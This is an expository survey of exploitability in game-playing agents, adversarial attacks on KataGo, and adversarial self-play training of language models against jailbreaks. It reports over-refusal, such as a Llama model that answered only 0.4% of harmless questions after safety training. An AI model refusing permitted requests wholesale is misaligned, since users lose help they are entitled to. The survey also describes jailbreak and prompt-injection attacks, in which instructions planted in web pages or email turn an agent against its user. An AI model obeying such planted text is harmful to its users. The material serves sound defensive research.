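Whether a convergence proof applies also depends on how the strategy is represented. Kubicek and colleagues explain that the earlier proofs for regularized methods such as MMD and R-NaD describe a strategy by the probabilities of complete plans or sequences of moves, whereas a network outputs probabilities for the next move. They cite a recent proof that also covers next-move probabilities. But Holeček and Lisý acknowledge that their own system, which uses R-NaD, meets each assumption of its convergence result only approximately, because it relies on neural networks,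 sampled games and a learned model of the rules that changes during training.

### Exact measurements in five games

Theory can't tell us which deep method works best. Most earlier studies that measured the exact exploitability of deep methods used tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues argue that such games test whether an agent can learn precise probabilities for a few situations it meets repeatedly, whereas a large game requires it to play well in situations it has never seen.

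They wrote software that can calculate an agent's exploitability in under two minutes on ordinary hardware for five games, which have 6 to 27 million information states and up to 29 billion positions. Four of the games are phantom tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 dark hex, each in two versions. Players can't see each other's pieces, and a player who tries an occupied cell has to choose another in the standard version but loses the turn in the "abrupt" version. In the fifth game, liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and they make rising claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The software represents strategies by the probabilities of each player's own sequences of moves, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game.

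Rudolph and colleagues used it to compare seven algorithms. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER represented fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, respectively. The others were R-NaD, MMD and two generic policy-gradient methods, PPO and PPG. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO and PPG also limit the size of each policy update and usually give a bonus for randomizing, much as MMD does.

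Each algorithm was trained on each game with 50 combinations of settings, three times per combination, and the best five combinations were then run ten more times. In total there were 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. MMD, PPO and PPG did best, about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was never competitive. PSRO did badly except in ordinary dark hex, a game the first player can win every time without randomizing, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. Direct matches between the agents gave a similar ranking, so win rates weren't misleading here.

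The contrast with the original, table-based algorithms is striking. The table below gives their exploitability after 512 iterations, along with PSRO's results over 50 combinations of settings:

| Game | Fictitious play (table) | CFR (table) | Discounted CFR (table) | PSRO, 10th percentile | PSRO, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
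| Abrupt dark hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A typical PSRO agent therefore lost almost every game to a best-responding opponent. Training each best response for longer made the results worse, possibly because fewer best responses then fit into the 10 million steps. MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. Discounted CFR, which gives less weight to old regrets, had an exploitability hundreds of times lower, but it needs a table entry for every information state. The deep methods are meant for games where such a table would be too large.

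Earlier studies may have underestimated PPO because they set its bonus for randomizing too low. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use 0 to 0.01 by default.

The results show that a convergence theorem for a table-based algorithm is weak evidence of how well its deep-learning version will perform. Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have proved that generic methods are better. Four of the five games are similar, PSRO and NFSP have dozens of newer variants, and preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving after 10 million steps.

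### Trained exploiters in larger games

Holeček and Lisý trained agents partly on imaginary games generated by a learned model of the rules. They couldn't compute best responses for Goofspiel with 13 cards or Battleship on a 5 × 5 board, so they trained exploiters instead, with the same amount of training against every agent. They trained ten PPO exploiters from each seat for 3,000 updates, measured their winnings over 100,000 games, and kept the best result for each seat. The sum of the two results is twice the exploitability as Rudolph and colleagues define it.

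In Goofspiel, the exploiters won 0.73 from MMD agents, 0.36 from R-NaD agents and 0.17 from R-NaD agents trained with the learned model. In direct matches, the agents trained with the model did no better than those trained without it, so win rates would not have shown the difference. In Battleship, the exploiters won less from MMD agents (1.02) than from R-NaD agents (1.16). Holeček and Lisý stress that these numbers are lower bounds and comparable only at the same budget. Even at the same budget, an agent may score well because its weaknesses are hard for PPO to find.

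*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) presents Solly, an agent that learned small versions of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits that players hold, through self-play with R-NaD. In the two-player game, Solly won 55% of 1,000 hands against OpenAI's o3 model and 48% of 100 hands against veteran Wall Street players. It won only 44% of 1,000 hands against an agent trained with Q-learning to exploit it.

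In the three-player game, exploiters won about 1 of a possible 2 units per round from an early version of Solly, and about 0.25 from later versions. A larger exploiter network did no better, which suggests that network size wasn't limiting the exploiters, though another learning algorithm might have won more. R-NaD has no convergence guarantee with three players. The test put one exploiter against two copies of Solly, so it doesn't show how Solly would fare against two colluding opponents.

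The results for the fighting game Street Fighter II are much worse. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with five methods and then trained a PPO exploiter against the highest-rated agents from each. One of the methods, league training, maintains a population that includes agents whose job is to exploit the others. These are the results for agents on the left and right sides of the screen:

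| Training method | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learning speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The ratings imply that the best league agent on the left would beat the best independent PPO agent on the right about 95% of the time. Yet exploiters beat the league agent 94% of the time and the PPO agent 91% of the time. An equilibrium strategy would have limited the exploiters to about 50% wins. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

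### Superhuman play without a measurement

Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, far too many for an exact calculation. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. The program trains by self-play, using a method similar to MMD, and searches before each move. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history.

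Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. This was a harder test than DeepNash, an earlier program trained with R-NaD, faced in 2022. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games online against opponents who didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it won.

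Ataraxos's search normally keeps the chosen move close to what its network would play. When Sokota and colleagues removed this restriction, the program's Elo rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 that the network achieved without search. The search had become too specialized, adapting to quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share. The researchers also found that reducing the pull towards random play too quickly during training often made the agent easy to exploit.

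Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, got similar results in a fast war game with hidden territory. They used PPO to train the agent against the current version of itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. In two months on the public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

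Straka and colleagues deployed a network whose parameters were a running average over training. This differs from the average strategy that the theorems call for, but after the early stages of training it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest version. They suggest that the averaged network retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest version no longer faces.

The evaluations of both agents used match results and ratings and did not measure exploitability. The matches are some evidence against simple weaknesses, since one of the best human players played the same Generals.io agent 256 times and won only 26% of the games. But Solly's exploiters each trained for a million steps, far more practice than any person could get. Go programs also had superhuman records before researchers trained opponents that beat them.

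## Why do superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents?

Computer programs have played Go far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time, in 97% of games. This opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into a rare kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. Three attempts to remove the weakness made some attacks harder, but none stopped new adversaries from winning.

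### A game that should favour robustness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect a strong Go program to be hard to exploit. The game is zero-sum, so learning to resist hostile opponents doesn't conflict with learning to play well. An adversary can only make legal moves, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter any pixel. And Go programs surpass humans by a much wider margin than the image classifiers and language models that earlier attacks fooled.

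Go also has an unbeatable strategy. Both players see the whole board, so perfect play needs no randomness. White receives a bonus that usually includes half a point, which rules out ties, so one colour can always force a win. A perfect player who took each colour half the time would never lose more than half its games. If an adversary wins 97% of games with the colours evenly split, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94 on the earlier scale from 0 to 1.

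### How KataGo learns

KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. KataGo improves on these first guesses by searching, as its developer explains in Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The program tries promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and extends the lines that look best. Each step of this search is called a visit.

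KataGo plays many games against itself and searches before each move. The search makes it stronger than the network alone, so the network can improve by learning to predict the moves that the search favours, as well as who won. A better network makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the strongest network of mid-2022 took the equivalent of 21,681 days on a single V100 graphics processor. This network plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and much better than the best humans when it searches with 4,096 visits per move.

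### Training an opponent to beat it

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in almost the same way, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required being able to run the network on any position but not access to its parameters. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then ones that searched more.

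The first adversary exploited a scoring rule. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search sometimes passed while stray enemy stones still kept its territory from counting. After just 20 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 99.9% of games this way. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

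Repeating the attack on the patched KataGo produced an adversary with an entirely different strategy. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about a tenth of what KataGo's own training took. Using 600 search visits per move, the adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which used 4,096. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games when it used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

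An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to beat one particular agent rather than to play the game well. One such policy beats the Go program KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs.

People can learn the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading programs.

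### Rings of stones

The games on the website *Adversarial policies in Go* show how the attack works. KataGo surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as almost any amateur would. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

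Wu suspects that the network relies on shortcuts for judging whether a group is safe. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. But an eye is false if the stones around it belong to separate pieces that the opponent can capture one at a time. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails if the pieces are connected by a longer route, as they are in a ring, so a ring can survive with two eyes that both look false.

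In that example, a safe ring looks doomed, while in the attack KataGo treats a doomed ring as safe. Both mistakes fit Wu's explanation that patterns which hold for ordinary groups fail when a group loops back on itself. People can be fooled at first too, but they usually understand the exception after a few examples.

### Measuring robustness by its cost

Exploitability isn't a very useful measure of progress in Go. A program that plays without randomness either always wins with the colour that can force a win, or loses every game to an opponent who knows its mistakes. Its exploitability is therefore either 0 or 1, and 0 is out of reach. Wu says nobody has rigorously solved Go even on a 6 × 6 board.

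Tseng and colleagues propose three more practical standards. A program is "human-robust" if it never makes a losing blunder that a human of ordinary skill would consistently avoid. Its training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest training that produces a successful adversary:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} \left\{ \text{cost of training } \pi' \; : \; \Pr[\pi' \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1 - p \right\}$$

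Here $\pi$ is the program under attack, and the adversary $\pi'$ may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. For $p$ = 50%, the robustness is at most the computation used to train $\pi$, because an attacker could repeat that training to get an equally strong program and win half of its games against $\pi$. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since another attack may need less computation.

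Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly extra search improves its results against a copy of itself whose search is fixed. If the program needs much more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, searching more is a poor remedy for the weakness.

### Practising on attack positions

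In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions typical of the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary, but after the adversary trained further against them, its win rate rose from 0% back up to 92%.

The same thing happened in 2024. Wu added positions from a newer adversary to the training data, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained a 2023 adversary for another 293 GPU-days against the updated network. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, using a larger, oblong ring.

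Another adversary, which doesn't rely on rings, exploits the rule against repeating an earlier position of the whole board. It sets up a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The rule forbids that recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

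### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to train a defender against successive attacks until no effective ones remained. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to defend against each adversary, and the final defender beat all the earlier ones. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

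The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played against the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings, and developed its own ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% as much training compute as the defender.

Training the ninth adversary and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, slightly more than the 6,600 or so that the defence added to KataGo's training. Most of that addition went into training adversaries for the defender to practise against. The ninth adversary's total is only 26% of the defender's, but that percentage understates the attack's compute relative to the defence, because 21,681 of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days had gone into the original KataGo network. The defence also made the program weaker at ordinary Go, since the original network beat the final defender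 in 66% of games.

### Changing the network

Like other leading Go programs of the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails for large ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a network in which every part of the board can directly influence every other. The program played at about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits per move. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which is weaker than an amateur, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without new training. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

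These are the main results for all three defences, with two for the undefended program:

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
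| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attack on the transformer took more compute than the program itself because the program was trained for only 563 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues used most of the attack's compute to train the original adversary, and adapting it to the transformer took only about 400 GPU-days.

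Alternating convolutional and transformer layers may help more. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained a network with this design on a million human games. In 24 of the adversary's games, provided by Wang and colleagues, the estimated probability of a successful attack was 24% against the new network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But these were existing games, and an adversary trained against the new network might do better.

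### Why the weakness persists

Self-play helps explain how the weakness arose. When KataGo plays itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither is likely to set the trap and exploit the mistake. Wu thinks rings occur in self-play, but very rarely.

Training made KataGo superhuman but left it far from a minimax strategy, which needs a good answer to every move an opponent could make, including moves no strong player would choose. Self-play mostly teaches KataGo good answers to the moves it would make itself. The proofs that idealized self-play converges don't apply to KataGo, because it learns from limited searches that improve on its current play, not from exact best responses.

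The rarity of rings in the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the defended networks had trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones. The adversaries varied the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. To a human, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop. Wu points out that the number of combinations grows very quickly once we count different eye sizes, empty points shared between groups, and fights involving three or four groups. Some configuration will therefore be missing however many examples developers add.

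More search helps only to a limited extent, because the search uses the network both to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates a ring as almost certainly safe, the search is unlikely to examine moves that would rescue it. Tseng and colleagues found that none of the defended programs gained as much from extra search against the strongest adversaries as against copies of itself.

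They suggest that other training methods, such as PSRO or the regularized method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might discover attacks like this one during training and learn to resist them. But neither method was among the best when Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in smaller games. The program could also keep learning while it is under attack. All the attacks described here were trained against frozen copies, so the adversary had unlimited time to find a weakness that its target would not learn to fix.

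### Have the defences made attacks harder?

None of the defences is secure, but some attacks have become harder. Wang and colleagues' original adversary quickly learned to beat KataGo even when it searched a lot. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training had stopped helping. At low search, however, the defence did not make the attack harder. The same adversary took about 500 GPU-days to reach a 60% win rate at 256 visits, less than the original adversary had taken to learn to exploit the undefended program.

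Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks to train on. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Defending against a known attack takes comparatively little computation.

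In the March 2026 interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The interview is adapted from an earlier podcast, so it may not describe the newest networks. According to KataGo's training website, the main training run began using transformers in August 2026, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. The earlier transformer's defeat suggests that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself, though the new networks are much stronger and have a different design.

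As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The ratings on KataGo's website come only from games between KataGo networks, so they may not reflect weaknesses that all the networks share.

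## Do the guarantees carry over to language models?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. Several research groups now train the two sides against each other, with one language model writing attacks and another answering them. Two of these groups have proved that if the answering model plays an equilibrium of this game, the model that scores the answers will judge its response to every prompt safe. Nobody has proved that training reaches an equilibrium, and failure rates after training range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the model and the test.

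### Refusal as a security strategy

The game comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method called Self-RedTeam. An attacker sends a prompt, a defender answers it, and a reward model scores the answer. A harmful answer scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on how helpful it is. A refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender is trained to raise the score and the attacker to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

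Let $u(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the expected score when the attacker plays $\pi_A$ and the defender plays $\pi_D$. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_D^*$ form a Nash equilibrium, then for every prompt $y$

$$u(y, \pi_D^*) \ge u(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \ge u(\pi_A^*, \text{refuse}) = 0$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker can't lower the score by always sending $y$, and the second because the defender can't raise it by refusing everything. So the expected score is at least 0 for every prompt. This is the minimax argument again, with refusal as the strategy that guarantees a score of 0.

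The bound weakens gradually as the players move away from equilibrium. If the attacker could still lower the score by $a$ and the defender could still raise it by $b$, the expected score on any prompt is at least $-(a+b)$. But the attacker in a training run, like any trained exploiter, gives only a lower bound on $a$.

### What the theorem assumes

"Safe" here means that the reward model detects no harm, so at equilibrium the defender can still give any kind of harmful answer that the reward model misses. Liu and colleagues tested whether their results depended on one judge. They trained a model with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of their usual WildGuard, and the model did better on 8 of 11 measures. They also scored some attacks with judges not used in training and still found fewer failures than before training. This suggests that the defenders didn't merely learn the quirks of one judge,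 though all the judges may share some mistakes.

A defender that refuses everything also meets the bound, and may even be playing an equilibrium strategy. Suppose no answer to some plainly harmful request scores above 0. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses every prompt, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a game that scores only harm. They suggest looking for the most helpful defender among those that never fail.

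This problem also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues compared their method with an existing one, LLM-LAT, which removed nearly all harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the model then answered only 0.4% of harmless test questions, down from 92.4%.

To discourage blanket refusal, Self-RedTeam gives the attacker both harmful and benign prompts to rewrite, and rewards the attacker when the defender refuses a benign one. Training also rewards both roles for following a set format, and the attacker for preserving the intent of the original prompt. The theorem omits these last two rewards, which aren't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues argue that these rewards in effect restrict which strategies each player may use, and that the theorem still holds among the permitted strategies.

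This argument has a gap because the proof compares the defender with one that refuses every prompt, and the rules forbid refusing benign prompts. The proof can be repaired if some permitted strategy never scores below 0. For example, the defender could refuse harmful prompts and answer benign ones safely, but it would have to be able to tell the two apart.

In a conversation, a defender that doesn't remember every earlier prompt may be unable to prevent all harm and still be useful. La Malfa and colleagues consider a prompt that is useful to answer in one conversation and harmful to answer in another. A defender that sees only the current prompt has to treat both cases alike, so if it must never cause harm, it has to refuse even in the harmless conversation. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the information that separates the two cases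 may have come earlier.

Self-RedTeam also uses one network for both roles. An update to a shared network changes the attacker and the defender together, so training could settle at a point where one of them would still gain by changing alone. Sharing takes 44–48% longer than training a defender on fixed attacks but needs no more GPU memory. However, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

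Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training leads to one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. According to *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), this kind of training tends to go wrong in two ways. The attacker settles on a few strategies that work well, and the defender forgets how to handle earlier attacks. These problems make each other worse and lead to what the paper calls a "shallow equilibrium", in which the defender looks safer than it is. *DACE* proposes rewarding the attacker for variety and having the defender practise on old attacks.

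### Safety for every sampled answer

Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so their average score on a prompt can be safe even when some answers are harmful. If the defender gives an answer worth 0.5 to some prompt 90% of the time and a harmful one worth −1 the other 10%, its expected score is 0.35, well above 0. A Nash equilibrium allows these harmful answers if the attacker never sends that prompt, because they then don't lower the defender's score.

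*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by treating the game as sequential. The defender sees the prompt before it answers, so the paper requires it to play a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Let $M(y)$ be the highest score available for prompt $y$. The defender can always refuse, and refusing never scores below 0, so $M(y) \ge 0$. If the defender gave any answer worth less than $M(y)$ with positive probability, its average score would be below $M(y)$, and it could do better by always giving the best answer. So every answer it might give scores exactly $M(y)$, which is at least 0, and none is harmful.

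The rewards in MAGIC's training fit this argument well. Leaving out a format reward that only the attacker receives, the defender's scores are these:

| Defender's response | Original request harmful | Original request benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Only harmful answers score below 0. Refusing everything meets the safety bound but isn't an equilibrium strategy here, because answering a benign request scores 1 point more than refusing it. Ruling out that strategy is an improvement on the simpler theorem.

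A language model normally gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so it can't satisfy the condition exactly. It can come close on any one prompt. A harmful answer to a harmful request scores 3 points less than a refusal, so if the defender's average score on that prompt is within 0.03 of the maximum, it answers harmfully at most 1% of the time. But training measures the average score over all the prompts the attacker sends. If the attacker sends 10,000 harmful prompts equally often and the defender always answers three of them harmfully, its average score falls by only 0.0009.

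The proof also never uses the attacker's strategy or rewards. It assumes that the defender already responds to every possible prompt as well as it can, which is most of the goal of safety training. In practice, the attacker is useful because it finds prompts on which the defender fails.

### Why AdvGame isn't zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues train separate attacker and defender networks with a method called AdvGame. They reject the zero-sum form, in which the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, because the attacker would then win whenever it made the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. They consider this too easy for the attacker and expect it to produce a defender that isn't robust.

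AdvGame's attacker instead has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one, or the reverse. The attacker is rewarded if the defender complies with an originally harmful request or deflects an originally benign one. *CoER* (2026) also drops the zero-sum form for agents that use tools, because an agent can complete its user's task and still be compromised.

AdvGame also penalizes each player for moving away from its original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With this penalty, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which the defender gives answer $z$ to prompt $y$ with probability

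$$\pi_D^*(z \mid y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y)\, e^{R(y,z)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. No answer that the original model might give ever becomes impossible. Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully half of the time. With AdvGame's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium rate is about 0.005% if the harmful answer is worth 1 point less than the safe one, but 12% if the judge sees a difference of only 0.2. Even perfect convergence would therefore not guarantee zero failures.

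### Failure rates after training

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one of them a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. They used 26,000 requests, half harmful and half benign, and let the attacker rewrite half of each kind. They then tested the models on 11 fixed benchmarks and against three programs that adapt their attacks to the model. Here are some of the results before and after training:

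| Model | Failures on WildJailbreak attacks | Failures on HarmBench attacks | Failures on plain harmful requests | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 26.5% → 17.8% | 2.2% → 0.5% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 27.8% → 16.1% | 2.7% → 0.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 13.1% → 6.4% | 2.2% → 0% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 25.9% → 14.4% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
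| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 65.4% → 22.1% | 55.3% → 1.9% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The benign prompts in the last column look harmful. An equilibrium defender would have a failure rate of zero in every column if the judges in the tests agreed with the one used in training. The models' failure rates are close to zero on plain requests but not on attacks, even though their harmlessness rate against their own training attacker settled near 100%. As in Go, success against a training partner was weak evidence of success against other opponents.

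Wen and colleagues and Paulus and colleagues both tested their methods on Qwen2.5-7B, and both included the version that Liu and colleagues had released. WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed sets of prompts, while PAIR, GCG and X-Teaming search for attacks on the particular model. These are the failure rates:

| Attack | Measured in the experiments on | Before training | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
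|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | MAGIC | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | – |
| WildJailbreak | AdvGame | 69.6% | 41.1% | – | 8.5% |
| DAN | MAGIC | 32.7% | 32.3% | 4.3% | – |
| DAN | AdvGame | 36.3% | 36.3% | – | 10.3% |
| PAIR | MAGIC | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% | – |
| PAIR | AdvGame | 45.0% | 37.2% | – | 7.2% |
| GCG | MAGIC | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% | – |
| GCG | AdvGame | 61.6% | 23.4% | – | 25.3% |
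| X-Teaming | MAGIC | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% | – |

The three groups got different results on DAN. Liu and colleagues reported that Self-RedTeam lowered this model's failure rate from 39.0% to 22.2%, but the other two groups found almost no improvement. They used different judges, and the released version may not match the one in the original tests. Either difference could have affected the measurements. The improvement on WildJailbreak appeared in all three sets of tests.

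MAGIC's 19.8% failure rate on WildJailbreak shows that the defender hadn't reached the equilibrium in the theorem. Disagreement between judges can't explain the result, because the same judge, Qwen3Guard, scored the answers in training and in this test. The theorem also concerns the worst prompt, whereas a benchmark reports an average. An attacker who knows one prompt that always works can keep sending it, so lowering the failure rate from 70% to 20% makes a working prompt harder to find but doesn't improve the worst case.

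Attackers can also try more than once. In the X-Teaming test, 43.0% of individual prompts succeeded against the MAGIC model, but when the program had ten attempts at each harmful request, it succeeded at least once for 85.4% of them.

AdvGame's lower failure rates sometimes came with fewer answers to benign prompts. Its version of Llama answered 69.9% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. AdvGame's training covers only attacks in natural language, which may be why it did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG.

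### How much does a learning attacker help?

All three groups also trained defenders against an attacker that didn't improve, or on fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B had a failure rate on WildJailbreak of 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, the rates were nearly the same (10.4% and 10.6%). Both versions included extra training to preserve the model's conversational ability. Without it, self-play lowered the WildJailbreak rate further, to 27.2%, but the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 38% to 21%.

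In AdvGame, freezing the attacker raised the failure rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. Two design choices that have less to do with game theory had larger effects. The failure rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two answers, and to 49.5% when the training examples came from the current networks instead of from a running average of those networks.

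In MAGIC, the defender trained against a frozen attacker failed less often than the one trained with the full method (12.7% versus 19.8%), but it also answered fewer of the harmless questions in another test (81.2% versus 94.5%). A defender trained on plain harmful requests, with no attacker, also failed 12.7% of the time, but it answered only about half of the benign WildJailbreak prompts. On these tests, training against a learning attacker mainly made the defender more willing to answer harmless requests.

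### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes by far the largest experiment of this kind, run by OpenAI. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. OpenAI started with the model GPT-5.5 and trained it as an attacker against a population of defenders. Training this attacker, also called GPT-Red, took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

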